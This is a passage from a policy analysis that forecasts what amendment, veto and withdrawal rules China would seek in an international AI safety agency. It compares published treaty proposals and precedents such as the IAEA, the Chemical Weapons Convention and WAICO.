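Huang also proposes that richer members pay into a fund for technology transfer and share a pool of computing power. Developing countries would welcome this, and China could support it as their champion. China might be less enthusiastic if other members expected it, as one of the two leading AI countries, to provide much of the money.

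### Amendments and withdrawal

China would not want a majority to be able to remove protections it had won in the founding treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can defeat an amendment by voting against it, though Scher and colleagues note that technical changes are easier to pass. China would probably ask for the same two procedures in an AI agency, and then argue that training limits and inspection rules were too important to count as technical.

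The precedents do not all favour consensus. China joined the IAEA in 1984 even though two thirds of the agency's members can adopt and ratify an amendment that binds the rest. The IAEA was already 27 years old, so China had little chance of changing its rules, but it would help write the rules of a new AI agency. As a fallback, China could let two thirds of members adopt an amendment, as long as no state had to follow it without ratifying it.

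In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, amendments would take effect once the members of the Executive Council agreed, and other countries could only make recommendations. This would give China great power over the treaty, but would be very hard to reconcile with its promise that every country should help make the rules for AI. China would probably publicly support a wider vote while making sure that it and a few partners could block amendments.

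China would need a veto less if it could easily leave the agency. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that governments will prefer agreements they can leave, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. A government with too little freedom under an agreement may break it instead. WAICO requires a year's notice to withdraw, but China might want a shorter notice period for an agency that could inspect its laboratories. A very short period would be dangerous, since a government could announce its withdrawal as soon as inspectors came close to finding a violation.

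### Where published proposals and forecasts differ

Outsiders who design AI treaties often either give China more power than this forecast expects it to demand or leave it out. Scher and colleagues offer China a veto because they believe no agreement can work without both China and the United States. That is a good reason to offer a veto, but not evidence that China would insist on one. China has signed inspection treaties that gave it no veto when it had enough votes or other protections.

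Other published treaty proposals concentrate on what an agency should do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several, including one from the campaign group PauseAI that would create an "international AI safety agency". PauseAI wants to bring in the United States and China first, then the European Union. Miotti and Wasil propose a UN treaty with an organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. Placing it within the UN would appeal to Beijing, but China's attitude would still depend on how members voted on enforcement.

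Huang's design is unusual for a proposal from a scholar at a Chinese university because it includes binding safety standards and compliance checks. States would have equal votes in the main assembly, but a centre for testing advanced models could have its own voting rules. An advisory council would give governments, developers and affected communities an equal voice, which is more influence for non-governmental groups than Chinese officials normally accept. He published the article a week after 29 countries had founded WAICO, which cannot set binding safety standards for its members or check their compliance, so his plan is better evidence of what Chinese scholars can propose than of what Beijing wants.

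Belfield thinks an agency of the United States and its allies is more likely than one that also includes China. He cites the general US-China rivalry, China's objections to chip controls and Western fears of Chinese spying. He also expects on-site inspections to come late, as they did in the nuclear field. The IAEA was well over a decade old when it agreed its model rules for full inspections. Since he wrote, the US and Chinese governments have begun a regular dialogue on AI, but neither has offered to admit the other's inspectors.

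If Belfield is right, China would face an agency whose founders had already settled the voting rules. It was in that position when it applied to the WTO, and it accepted terms that no other member had to meet. It would have less reason to accept such terms again, because it could stay in WAICO, train its own models and wait until the founders realized they could verify little without it.
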